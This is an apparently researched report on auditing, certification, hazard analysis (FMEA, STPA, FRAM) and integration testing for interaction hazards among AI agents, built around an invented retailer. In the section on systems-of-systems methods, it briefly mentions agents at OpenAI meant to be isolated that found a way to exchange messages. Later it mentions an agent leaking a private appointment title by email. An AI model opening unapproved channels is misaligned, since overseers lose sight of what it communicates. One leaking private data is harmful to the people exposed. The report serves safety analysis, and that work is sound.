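Comparing a certified workplace with the average uncertified one can overstate the effect of certification. As an invented example, suppose a certified workplace and its uncertified match each start with 5 injury cases a year, while the average uncertified workplace starts with 6. Cases then fall to 3.6 at the certified workplace, 4.5 at its match and 5.4 at the average uncertified workplace. The certified workplace ends with 20% fewer cases than its match but a third fewer than the average, partly because it started with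 fewer cases than the average.

After removing the selection effect, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. Selection and improvement both matter to a customer choosing a supplier, because the certified supplier is safer either way, but a company deciding whether to adopt the standard should count only the improvement.

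Matching can't rule out every other explanation. A new director who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace old machinery in the same year, and researchers using matching would then attribute the machinery's effect to the certificate. Employers also record their own injuries, and some have reasons to record fewer. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, a podcast by a former construction chief executive who now sells a safety-rewards product, Kell describes how bonuses for zero lost-time injuries can lead to three-hour meetings about whether a cut finger counts.

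Results from other countries are less encouraging. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, OHSAS 18001 certification was only weakly related to accident rates, and it was more common in sectors with worse records, the opposite of the American selection effect. In Iran, one of three certified companies improved after certification. A comparison with three uncertified companies found no clear benefit, but six companies are too few to rule out a benefit. For the newer ISO 45001, *Enhancing OSH Performance* reports lower injury rates and fewer deaths at certified organisations in a sample of 100. That difference could arise as much from safer organisations choosing certification as from certification making them safer.

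BSI, which sells certification, says the American study was able to "conclusively prove" that such a standard works. Viswanathan and colleagues call their results "promising evidence" for ISO 45001. Their description is closer to what the evidence can support, because it comes from a single study of that standard's predecessor in one country.

### Hazards the standard does not name

Research on ISO 9001 may be more relevant to interacting agents. ISO 9001 covers the quality of products and services, so any effect on injuries is a side benefit of better management. Because ISO/IEC 42001 does not name interaction hazards, it would have to help with them in much the same way.

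ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, seems to have only a small side benefit for worker safety. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, injury rates declined slightly at those that adopted it, but total injury costs did not. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compared 92 countries from 1993 to 2012 and found that 1% more ISO 9001 certificates went with a 0.04% lower rate of occupational injury. At that rate, doubling a country's certificates would go with an injury rate about 3% lower. The association was stronger where the law protected workers poorly, perhaps because firms there had more basic problems left to fix. But the study used national figures, and a country that gains many certificates is probably changing in other ways that could also explain the lower injury rate.

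Worker safety is also a fairly easy side benefit to achieve. A factory that tidies its workflow to reduce defects may well remove things people trip over. It is less clear that a retailer would find the ordering loop by keeping better records of each agent.

### What auditors ask companies to fix

The corrective actions that companies take on after an audit give a more direct view of what auditors noticed and how companies responded than injury rates, which record neither. *Audit masquerade* (2024), by the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, examined 327 corrective actions. The podcast The Safety of Work, which interviewed Hutchinson about the paper, summarises the result as a weak connection between audits and improvements in physical safety. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits make work safer.

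Kell describes a construction site where staff proudly showed him folders of complete safety paperwork, but when he looked outside, the edge of the raised deck had no handrail. An auditor who read only the folders could have asked for a missing signature and left the edge unguarded. Fixing paperwork can still help in some cases. If the handrail was missing because nobody was responsible for checking, a written duty to check might also prevent the next gap.

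Auditors know about some of these problems. Hutchinson told Kell that auditors had spoken to him at length about sites that put on a show on the day of the audit. The auditors sometimes had to accept evidence that technically met a requirement while knowing something was not quite right. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would face the same difficulty with the retailer's four separate risk assessments.

Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, identify further reasons why safety audits fail, including low worker participation, auditors who lack skill or independence, and companies that start working towards the audit score instead of safety. They conclude that auditing has become a ritual and that people should treat it with caution. Neither they nor Hutchinson and his co-authors show that certification has no effect on injuries. Certification could reduce injuries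 because of what a company does to prepare for the audit, or because managers start to pay attention, even if the auditors' requests achieve little.

### Texas City, Nimrod and Pike River

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people. BP then commissioned a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety management at its five American refineries. The panel, which reported in 2007, looked closely at how BP had audited the refineries, though its task was not to establish the cause of the explosion.

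BP audited its process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases). The panel found that these audits concentrated on whether legally required management systems were in place, and much less on whether they worked. It also criticised the auditors' qualifications, BP's reliance on its own staff as auditors and the limited review of their findings. BP had also treated falling personal injury rates as a sign that process safety was improving, but measures that prevent many injuries, such as gloves and handrails, do not stop a tower from overfilling.

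The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane in September 2006 resembles an interaction hazard more closely. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. Part of the duct dated from the original 1960s design. Engineers extended it in the 1970s and added in-flight refuelling equipment in the 1980s. The danger depended on how the fuel system and the duct affected each other, so an engineer who checked only the refuelling equipment could have missed it.

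BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before the accident, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one should have revealed the danger. When BAE presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed this partly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

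A safety case requires much more technical analysis than a management-system audit, but the Nimrod's safety case still missed the fire risk. A more demanding document will therefore not necessarily solve the problem. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the loss, but the people using the method treated it as a formality, and the independent reviewer did not stop them.

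Another of Hutchinson's examples is the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, which had a ventilation plan that seemed to contain sensible controls and supposedly followed the best international standards. The plan could not control the gas, and an explosion in 2010 killed 29 people. Hutchinson argues that the plan made matters worse, because a manager who believed that a systematic plan covered ventilation had less reason to worry about gas.

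### When the warning was there

Audits do sometimes find serious hazards. *Why safety audits fail*, an article in the British trade magazine HSM, describes the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, in which 167 people died. The crew had left the fire pumps on manual control and could not reach them to start them. Auditors had warned about this practice five years earlier.

The same article describes a 2016 crash on New Jersey's transit system that killed one person and injured 114. A federal audit had asked for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on board, and they were still missing when the train crashed. (Extinguishers would not have kept the train from crashing, so this audit cannot count as having found the cause.)

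The largest collection of such cases comes from Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*. They read 44 reports on major accidents and picked out the passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done but did not. They grouped the failures into four categories:

- The audit misjudged how serious a threat was.
- It dealt poorly with known problems that were getting worse.
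- People were confused about its purpose and scope.
- It paid too little attention to critical hazards, by concentrating on paperwork or by "failing silently", which means missing a threat while praising the company's performance.

Accident reports cannot show how often audits fail, because the accidents that audits prevent produce no reports. If auditors caught 90% of serious hazards and companies fixed all of those, every accident would come from the 10% that auditors missed, and every investigation would describe a failed audit. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a faint warning look much clearer than it did at the time.

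The reports are better evidence of how audits fail. Missed hazards that nobody notices are a particular problem for customers who see only the certificate. Suppose one company in ten has a serious hazard. If auditors find such hazards half the time and raise no false alarms, a clean audit lowers the chance that a company has one from 10% to about 5%. If they find only one hazard in ten, the chance falls to about 9%. A customer that skips its own checks because of a clean audit may be worse off than if nobody had done an audit.

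### Why nobody has measured the effect on disasters

Injuries are common enough for a study to detect a moderate improvement. Suppose a study compares 300 certified workplaces with 300 similar uncertified ones, and the uncertified workplaces average five injuries a year each, or 1,500 in total. If certification reduces injuries by 20%, the certified group has 1,200. If injuries occur independently, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 50, so a gap of 300 is easy to detect.

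Now suppose that each uncertified workplace has a one-in-1,000 chance of a major accident each year. Over ten years, researchers would expect three accidents in the uncertified group. If certification again reduced the risk by 20%, they would expect 2.4 in the certified group. No statistical method can reliably tell these apart. The usual approximation for how much data each group needs is:

workplace-years = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

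Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly accident rates without and with certification, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the customary 5% significance level. For rates of 0.001 and 0.0008, the formula gives about 350,000 workplace-years per group. A group of 300 workplaces would take more than 1,000 years to accumulate that much data. Even if certification halved the risk, the study would take more than 150 years.

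National figures have the same problem. In *Twice as likely to die*, Wassenaar (2024) argues that auditing has failed to improve safety in New Zealand, where people are about twice as likely to be killed at work as in Australia. Work-related deaths there fell from 110 in 2019 to 69 in 2020, but one event explains roughly half of the fall, because 22 people died after a volcano erupted during tourist visits in December 2019. The two countries may also differ in their mix of industries, and Wassenaar accepts that more research is needed to establish a link between the legal duties and safety outcomes.

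A company's own clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. A refinery with a 1% chance of disaster each year, which most people would consider alarming, still has a 74% chance of going 30 years without one.

Without outcome studies on disasters, we don't know whether audits help prevent them. A 20% reduction in injuries is not evidence that they do, and Texas City is a good reason not to assume that fewer injuries mean a lower risk of disaster.

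### From injuries to agents

Some AI failures are like everyday injuries. If the retailer's refunds agent wrongly refuses refunds, customers will complain, and staff can count the complaints, look for a cause and check whether the number falls. A certified management system could plausibly help, as OHSAS 18001 seems to have done with injuries in the United States, although nothing suggests that the benefit would also be 20%.

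Interaction hazards fit the comparison less well. The ordering loop could run every night unnoticed, whereas a worker who breaks an arm notices immediately. But if the retailer tracked orders against sales, it could gather evidence far faster than a refinery can, because its agents trade every day and a refinery may go decades without an explosion.

Other interaction hazards will be rare and large, like the attack on Hugging Face. For these, an AI company's clean history is no better evidence of safety than the refinery's 30 quiet years were, and probably worse, because the record comes from earlier versions of the agents.

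ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so it is also too early for a study as long as the American one, which used 22 years of certification records. Researchers would also need counts of AI failures, comparable to the government's injury data, that certified and uncertified companies record in the same way. The counts must separate failures of single agents from failures between agents. Otherwise, a study could correctly find that certified companies' chatbots give fewer wrong answers, and readers might take this as evidence about ordering loops.

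Researchers could do a study of corrective actions like *Audit masquerade* for AI without waiting for accidents, because certifiers already hold the reports from their ISO/IEC 42001 audits. If the certifiers' clients consented, researchers could count how many corrections only changed a document, how many changed what an agent can do, and how many concerned the connection between two agents. If several hundred audits of companies with connected agents led to almost no corrections of the last kind, it would be hard to argue that auditors were routinely finding interaction hazards.

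## Can hazard analysis find interaction hazards before agents are connected?

An auditor can check a company's search for interaction hazards only if the company has a workable way to search. Safety engineers have several methods of hazard analysis, which is a structured search, made before an accident, for the states and events that could cause harm. The retailer could do one on paper before its purchasing agent exchanged any messages with the supplier's sales agent. The results would depend heavily on the method, because some of the most common methods start with a part that breaks.

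### When nothing has failed

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. The analyst lists each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the whole. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and combines the scores into a priority number. For the retailer, one entry might list a forecast of 4,000 units instead of 400, with a tenfold order as the effect and a range check as the remedy.

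The analysis would not list the ordering loop, because both agents stay within their owners' tolerances and the analyst has no failure to record.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real case of this kind on the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them all, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An engineer inspecting either the device or the ferry for faults would have found none.

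The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was similar. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect the ground so that the software could shut down the engines. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, separates scenarios that are "unreliable but not unsafe" from those that are "unsafe but not unreliable". Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers the first group but misses the second.

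Leveson and Thomas also list the conditions under which engineers can study parts separately and add up the results. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them, and their interactions must make sense when examined in pairs. The retailer's agents clearly don't operate independently and do have feedback loops, and they probably break the other two conditions as well. FMEA also needs a list of ways each part can fail, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the ways agents built on language models fail are less predictable than those of rule-based software.

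### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because nothing kept the system within safe limits, whether or not a part failed. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for instance, identifies eight hazards, including a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its actual capabilities or autonomy.

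The analysis begins with losses, meaning anything that a person or organisation with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. The retailer might list three:

- L1: The retailer loses money.
- L2: Customers pay more than they should.
- L3: The supplier's other customers run short of goods.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. It must not name a part or a cause, so "the forecasting agent fails" does not qualify. The retailer might write these:

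- H1: Stock on hand and on order exceeds four weeks' sales (L1, L3).
- H2: A customer has kept a product and paid less for it than it cost the retailer (L1).
- H3: The retailer has committed more than €50,000 to one supplier in a week without human approval (L1).
- H4: A price stays above the list price although neither costs nor demand have risen (L2).

Each hazard is linked to the losses it can cause, so if the team had forgotten H4, a reviewer would have seen that L2 had no hazard. These links make it harder to overlook a profitable harm, which a risk team following ISO/IEC 42001 could easily do.

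The team turns each hazard into a constraint on the whole system. H1 becomes the constraint that stock on hand and on order must not exceed four weeks' sales. In the rest of the analysis, the team looks for ways the agents could break these constraints.

To answer that, the team draws a control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, its picture of the current state, and a control algorithm that selects the next action. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) uses this loop to explain the lander's crash. The controller received a false touchdown signal as feedback, its process model then showed the spacecraft on the ground, and it disabled the thrusters in mid-air.

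In the retailer's diagram, the risk committee is at the top. It sends limits down to the four agents and receives reports from them. The purchasing agent places orders and receives stock levels and delivery times. The pricing agent sets prices and sees what competitors charge. The diagram also has arrows for information that isn't a command, such as the forecast.

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. The retailer cannot change the supplier's sales agent, but the trading agreement gives it some influence over the messages. The retailer can therefore draw the sales agent as a box with known messages and an unknown interior. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) deals with the same problem in vehicles that must work together even though different companies may have designed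 them.

The drawing alone would show the retailer that the purchasing and sales agents form a loop, each taking the other's output as input. It would also show that the pricing and refunds agents both affect what a customer finally pays, but no arrow brings that final amount back to either of them. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers act on the same process, each may make assumptions about what the other is doing.

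### Unsafe control actions

The team now asks when each control action could cause a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the action, gives it when it should not (or in the wrong amount), gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The last applies only to actions with a duration.

An order is unsafe only in certain circumstances, so each entry must state them as they actually are, not as the agent believes them to be. For example, an entry could say "when demand has not risen." The agent's mistaken belief that demand has risen is a cause, which belongs in the next step.

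| Control action | Type | Unsafe when | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent lowers a price | Not given | The price has matched a competitor's above list price for a week, with costs and demand unchanged (H4) | No price stays above list for more than seven days unless costs or demand have risen |
| Refunds agent grants a refund | Given wrongly | The customer keeps a product bought at a reduced price, and the refund takes the net payment below cost (H2) | A refund on a kept product never exceeds the price paid minus the cost |
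| Purchasing agent places an order | Given wrongly | The order takes the week's total with one supplier above €50,000 without human approval (H3) | A human approves every order that takes the weekly total above €50,000 |
| Pricing agent changes a price | Mistimed | The price moves by more than 3% after the forecast and before the purchasing agent orders (H1) | No price moves by more than 3% between a forecast and the orders that rely on it |
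| Purchasing agent adds extra stock to its orders while delivery is slow | Wrong duration | The agent keeps adding extra stock although customers' demand has not risen (H1) | The extra stops after three nights unless customers' demand has risen |

All five can happen while every agent works exactly as its owner specified. An auditor or staff member could check each constraint against ordinary records. The second constraint would limit the refund on the product that cost €180 and sold for €340 to €160, so a search of last month's refunds would find any that were larger. Under the fifth constraint, with the response figures used earlier, an excess of 100 units could grow to about 154 units in three nights, instead of about 420 in ten.

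The constraint on high prices is weaker than the others. In the earlier example, the list price was €100, and competition would have pushed the price down to €90. Two pricing agents that settled at €100 would satisfy the constraint and still overcharge every customer by €10. The team used STPA to find the right question here, but the method did not give them a good threshold.

### How the harm could come about

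In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. The team works backwards through the loop and considers the controller, its algorithm, its process model and the feedback it receives.

The purchasing agent that keeps adding extra stock receives a correct delivery time from the sales agent but treats the delay as a sign of general scarcity. Its own orders caused the delay, but none of the messages it receives include this information. A different remedy from the three-night limit could be for the trading agreement to require the sales agent to state how much of any delay comes from the retailer's own orders.

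The team must also ask how a correct action could go wrong after an agent has sent it. Suppose the connection drops just after the purchasing agent places an order. The purchasing agent receives no confirmation, so it sends the order again, and the sales agent accepts both. Giving each order a unique number and requiring the sales agent to reject repeated numbers would prevent the duplicate order.

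People are also controllers, and STPA analyzes them in the same way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that timing and duration errors could be especially hard to overcome when an AI system is faster than the people controlling it. For example, a manager who reviews prices every Monday can give the right instruction days too late.

STPA is a worst-case analysis and does not estimate probabilities. The retailer can use it to find that orders and delivery times might amplify each other, but not to determine whether they do. For that, the retailer would need to know how strongly both agents respond, or to test the agents themselves. The worked example may also make the method look better than it is, because the hazards were known before the analysis started. A team that had never heard of ordering loops might draw the ring without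 recognizing the hazard.

### Methods for systems of systems

Military engineers have long had to connect systems built by separate programmes. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, presents a method that uses a computer for much of the search for interface hazards.

The analyst lists the systems, the possible connections between them and the messages they can exchange. For each system, the analyst applies guide words such as "none", "late" or "subtle incorrect" (wrong in a way the receiver cannot detect) to every incoming message. The analyst records whether each fault would cause harm or a faulty outgoing message, then lists the outgoing messages that the system's own failures could corrupt. A program joins these records into chains that begin with a failure in one system and end with harm in another, and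 ranks the chains by probability and consequence.

Redmond tried this on a simplified model of the US missile defence system. The program found 364 hazards among eleven component systems. When he added an invented twelfth system, it found 18 more without changes to the other 11 models. This would help the retailer, which could redo the model of one agent after an update and run the search again. The count of 364 is a poor measure of how dangerous missile defence is, because Redmond used representative data and many of the hazards were near-duplicates.

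Every chain must start with a failure, so the method cannot find the ordering loop. Redmond was open about this limit. He listed four other kinds of hazard that his method does not cover:

- Resource hazards arise when systems compete for something they share, like the agents that exhausted a common pool of credits.
- Interoperability hazards arise when one system misreads another, like the two companies that understood "deadline" differently.
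- Reconfiguration hazards arise while the set of connected systems is changing.
- Proximity hazards arise when one system affects another by a route that nobody defined as an interface.

The last of these comes closest to what happened at OpenAI, where agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. A diagram of the intended connections would have had no arrow between the agents. An STPA team might still have found the problem if it had listed "isolated agents exchange information" as a hazard and asked how that could happen.

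Redmond's rule for ending the search also works poorly for agents. He argued that, under suitable assumptions, the program could ignore chains of more than five links because each extra link usually makes a chain less likely. But in the ordering loop, every link is the agents' normal behaviour, so a longer chain is no less likely than a short one. Redmond noticed that some ways of combining probabilities allow a chain to continue forever and remain frequent. He called this a mathematical anomaly, but it is an ordinary possibility for agents that trade every night.

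Faults that occur together are also difficult to analyse because they can combine in so many ways. With ten inputs and ten guide words, there are 100 single faults. Redmond gives 9,000 combinations for two inputs and 720,000 for three, but these figures count each combination once for every order in which it can be listed. Without the repeats, there are 4,500 and 120,000, still far too many to examine by hand.

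The US Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), includes a task for systems of systems. The contractor starts from the systems, their interfaces and their combined use, and lists the hazards that exist only because the systems are combined, with requirements for removing or reducing them. The task shows that a standard can require this kind of search without prescribing a technique. However, a contractor who chose a technique that starts from failures could miss the same hazards as Redmond's method. The task also applies only when a contract calls for it.

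The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, does not assume that a hazard starts with a failure. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, such as "quote a delivery time". Each function can have an input, an output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. The analyst then estimates how much each output normally varies and looks for places where the variations could reinforce one another. The method suits language models, whose output varies even when nothing is wrong.

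For the retailer, FRAM would produce a map showing that delivery times and order sizes affect each other, which would be a good prompt for further work. But the basic method doesn't calculate whether the variations grow or die away, and it depends on the analyst's judgement of what variation is normal. It also leads less naturally to a list of constraints than STPA does.

### Searching a simulation

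Another approach is to simulate the agents many times and see what goes wrong. Nobody knows in advance which of a system's many features matter for safety, so Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, used machine learning to extract possible causal relationships from simulation models. Their example was a military system of systems.

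The retailer could simulate thousands of pairs of purchasing and sales agents with slightly different responses. A learning program might then detect that stock piles up when the loop's gain is above 1. The program produces a list of relationships for people to investigate, because a pattern in the runs does not prove a cause.

Simulation has an advantage over purely written methods. Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling argue that emergence becomes visible only when a system runs, and that no designer can write a rule in advance for how the parts will combine (in Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008, *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*). Their claim is too strong for the ordering loop, which a few lines of arithmetic can predict, but it may well be true of larger groups.

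A simulation cannot reveal hazards that depend on a feature its builders left out. *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis* (Blom, Stroeve and Bosse, 2013) examined how serious this limitation is in air traffic control, where both software and people can be modelled as agents. Earlier researchers had reduced a database of more than 4,000 hazards to 525 distinct ones. Models already used in safety studies could represent 58% of a random half of these hazards well. After Blom and colleagues expanded the set to 38 modelling components, it could represent 92% well and another 6% partly.

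The component that captured the most hazards, 41%, came from the modelling of multi-agent systems. One such component tracks what each agent believes about the others, so it can represent a misunderstanding spreading from agent to agent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate the retailer's agents, but the percentages come from analysts reasoning about what the models could represent, not from running them. Simulation helps to show what a hazard leads to, but people had to think of many of the hazards before they could be simulated, and most came from brainstorming sessions with pilots, controllers and other experts.

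Language-model agents are also harder to model than aircraft equipment, whose details modellers can usually take from technical specifications. If the retailer represents its purchasing agent as a simple formula, the retailer will miss cases where the agent misreads a message or accepts a new communication channel.

### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are the method's main advocates, so independent evidence deserves more weight.

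In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They divided 21 students into three groups. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance.

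| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

The students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took about 23% longer. That supports the claim that STPA finds more, but not the claim that it takes less time, at least for beginners. The measured time difference may be smaller than the real one, because each session had a two-hour limit and the STPA groups used nearly all of it.

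The three figures in the first column add up to exactly 1, so STPA's 44% seems to be its share of all the requirements the students reported, not of a known correct list. The experiment therefore does not show how many hazards all three methods missed. It also included only nine group sessions, and the systems were conventional machines with well-defined software.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that also models how developers build a machine-learning system and what its internal functions do. DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, but it was more complex and took longer. The number of hazards an analyst finds therefore depends partly on how much detail goes into the diagram. A larger number is not always better, because a team can inflate its total by describing the same hazard in several ways.

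### Cost, skill and help from language models

The number of questions in an STPA grows with the number of control actions. If the retailer's four agents and the supplier's sales agent have three control actions each, the four types of unsafe action give 60 questions. At 20 minutes per question, that is 20 hours of work. Twenty such agents would give 240 questions and 80 hours. The loss scenarios take further time. The number of possible groups of two or more agents rises much faster, from 26 to more than a million, so starting from hazards avoids most of the combinations. But to answer each question, the analyst has to identify every circumstance in which an action could be unsafe, which includes thinking of the other agents.

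Many software companies would still find this too much work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) note in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers rarely have safety training and that the traditional methods are too slow for fast-moving software projects. They used the language model GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The analysis covered 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Working through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

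This largely answers the complaint about how much work it takes to make lists. Someone still has to judge the lists, and Hong and colleagues examined possible controls for only three of the 50 hazards. They worked through a single example and did not measure what the model missed. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their software on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. They report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy.

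*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in such tools. A language model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a constraint that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe". The paper's tool creates a blank entry for each control action and each of the four types of unsafe control action, so the model does not have to remember every question. For each entry, the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why the type does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

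Two such analyses are hard to compare because models may use different words for the same thing. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared words, and its match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a version that compared meanings. A company that runs two models and counts the differences could badly misjudge how much they disagree.

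The results also depend on the choice of model. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, it recovered 18 of 21 principles for safe analysis with a pair of strong models and 12 with a weaker pair. If the retailer used the same model to run its agents and to analyse them, the analysis might also miss the same hazards as the agents.

Human analysts differ as well. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but that covers only the ways one action can go wrong, and doesn't guarantee that the team has listed every loss, drawn every arrow in the diagram or thought of every circumstance. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should make mistakes easier to spot, though a reviewer who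 knows nothing about the supplier's agent could still approve a diagram that leaves out an important message.

### When agents choose their partners

A control structure shows who is connected to whom, and agents may change those connections while they run. The purchasing agent might find a new supplier on a marketplace or start using a new tool. The retailer's diagram would then be out of date before anyone could revise it.

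Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour. They sort the changes by how much engineers can establish in advance. The retailer's agents could make changes of all four types:

| Type of change | What engineers can establish in advance | Retailer example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety | The purchasing agent changes its greeting |
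| I | Every permitted option is safe in all conditions | It switches between suppliers that the retailer has analysed and found safe in all conditions |
| II | Every option is known, but its safety depends on conditions that the system checks first | It uses a backup supplier only when open orders are below two weeks' sales |
| III | The options are unknown, or nobody can show beforehand that they are safe | It accepts any supplier's agent it finds |

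An analysis before deployment can cover the first three types of change, but for Type III the system has to assess each option as it arises. The objection is therefore correct only for agents that can make Type III changes. The retailer can turn a Type III change into a Type II change by giving the purchasing agent a list of suppliers and a condition to check before using each one, though it would then miss some good offers from suppliers not on the list.

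The retailer can also choose constraints that do not depend on who the partner is. The rule that extra stock stops after three nights works with any supplier because it restricts only the retailer's own agent. The weekly spending limit also works with any supplier if it covers the retailer's combined spending across all suppliers. But a rule that the sales agent must explain its delays works only with suppliers that have agreed to it.

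*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how software could enforce such constraints. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. Every tool works correctly, but the agent can read the title of a private medical appointment and repeat it in an email to colleagues. Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive a requirement that emails must not reveal private details, then turned it into a precise rule about which data may reach the email tool. In their design, separate software would intercept each tool call and block any that broke the rule.

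They then checked a formal model of this arrangement with a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways to leak private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than a series of successful trials, but it applies to a small model of one agent with known tools, not to a working product.

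The rules depend on labels that say what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. A company can label its own tools reliably, but in an open market it would have to rely on labels supplied by strangers. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels first. If the retailer let its purchasing agent deal with any supplier it found, a person or a program would have to vet the supplier or its labels before the first order.

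## How much can testing the assembled system show?

The retailer can run the agents together to check the suspicions raised by a hazard analysis. Reid and colleagues describe an "agent-system evaluation gap", in which every agent passes its own tests but the group fails. They propose assembling all the agents as the organisation will deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds.

### From simulation to live use

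The Gradient Institute's 2025 report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covers deployments that one organisation controls. It recommends four stages of testing, each of which risks more real harm than the one before. For the retailer, they might look like this:

1. In a simulation, the four real agents run an invented shop with invented customers and an invented supplier.
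2. In a sandbox, they use copies of the retailer's ordering and pricing software, but no order reaches the supplier.
3. In a pilot, they trade five products for real, and a member of staff approves every order.
4. In full deployment, they handle all products while staff monitor them.

If the results of one stage contradict those of the last, the retailer should find out why before continuing. The pilot can also mislead in a less obvious way if a staff member trims any order that looks too large, because this suppresses the ordering loop, which then appears only in full deployment.

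The length of each test run also matters, because an agent's next action depends on the messages it has accumulated. With the response figures used earlier, an excess of 100 units grows to only 133 after two rounds. That could pass for ordinary variation in demand, so a two-round test could easily miss the ordering loop.

### Injecting faults

Testers can cause faults instead of waiting for them. Reid and colleagues suggest injecting faults into handoffs, memory, tools and outside services, for example by delaying a reply, corrupting a message or making two tools return contradictory results. The testers then measure whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or amplifies it. The retailer could add 100 units to one forecast and track the orders for ten nights. If the excess grows, the retailer has found the loop and can estimate its gain from a few runs.

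In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. The fault took effect in 15,882 of them, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the model. Switching to a flat arrangement, which often left agents another route to the missing information, rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs. Switching the language model rescued less than 5%. A company that tested its agents separately could easily have spent its money on a better model. (The failure rates reflect the faults the researchers chose to inject, not how often messages go wrong in practice.)

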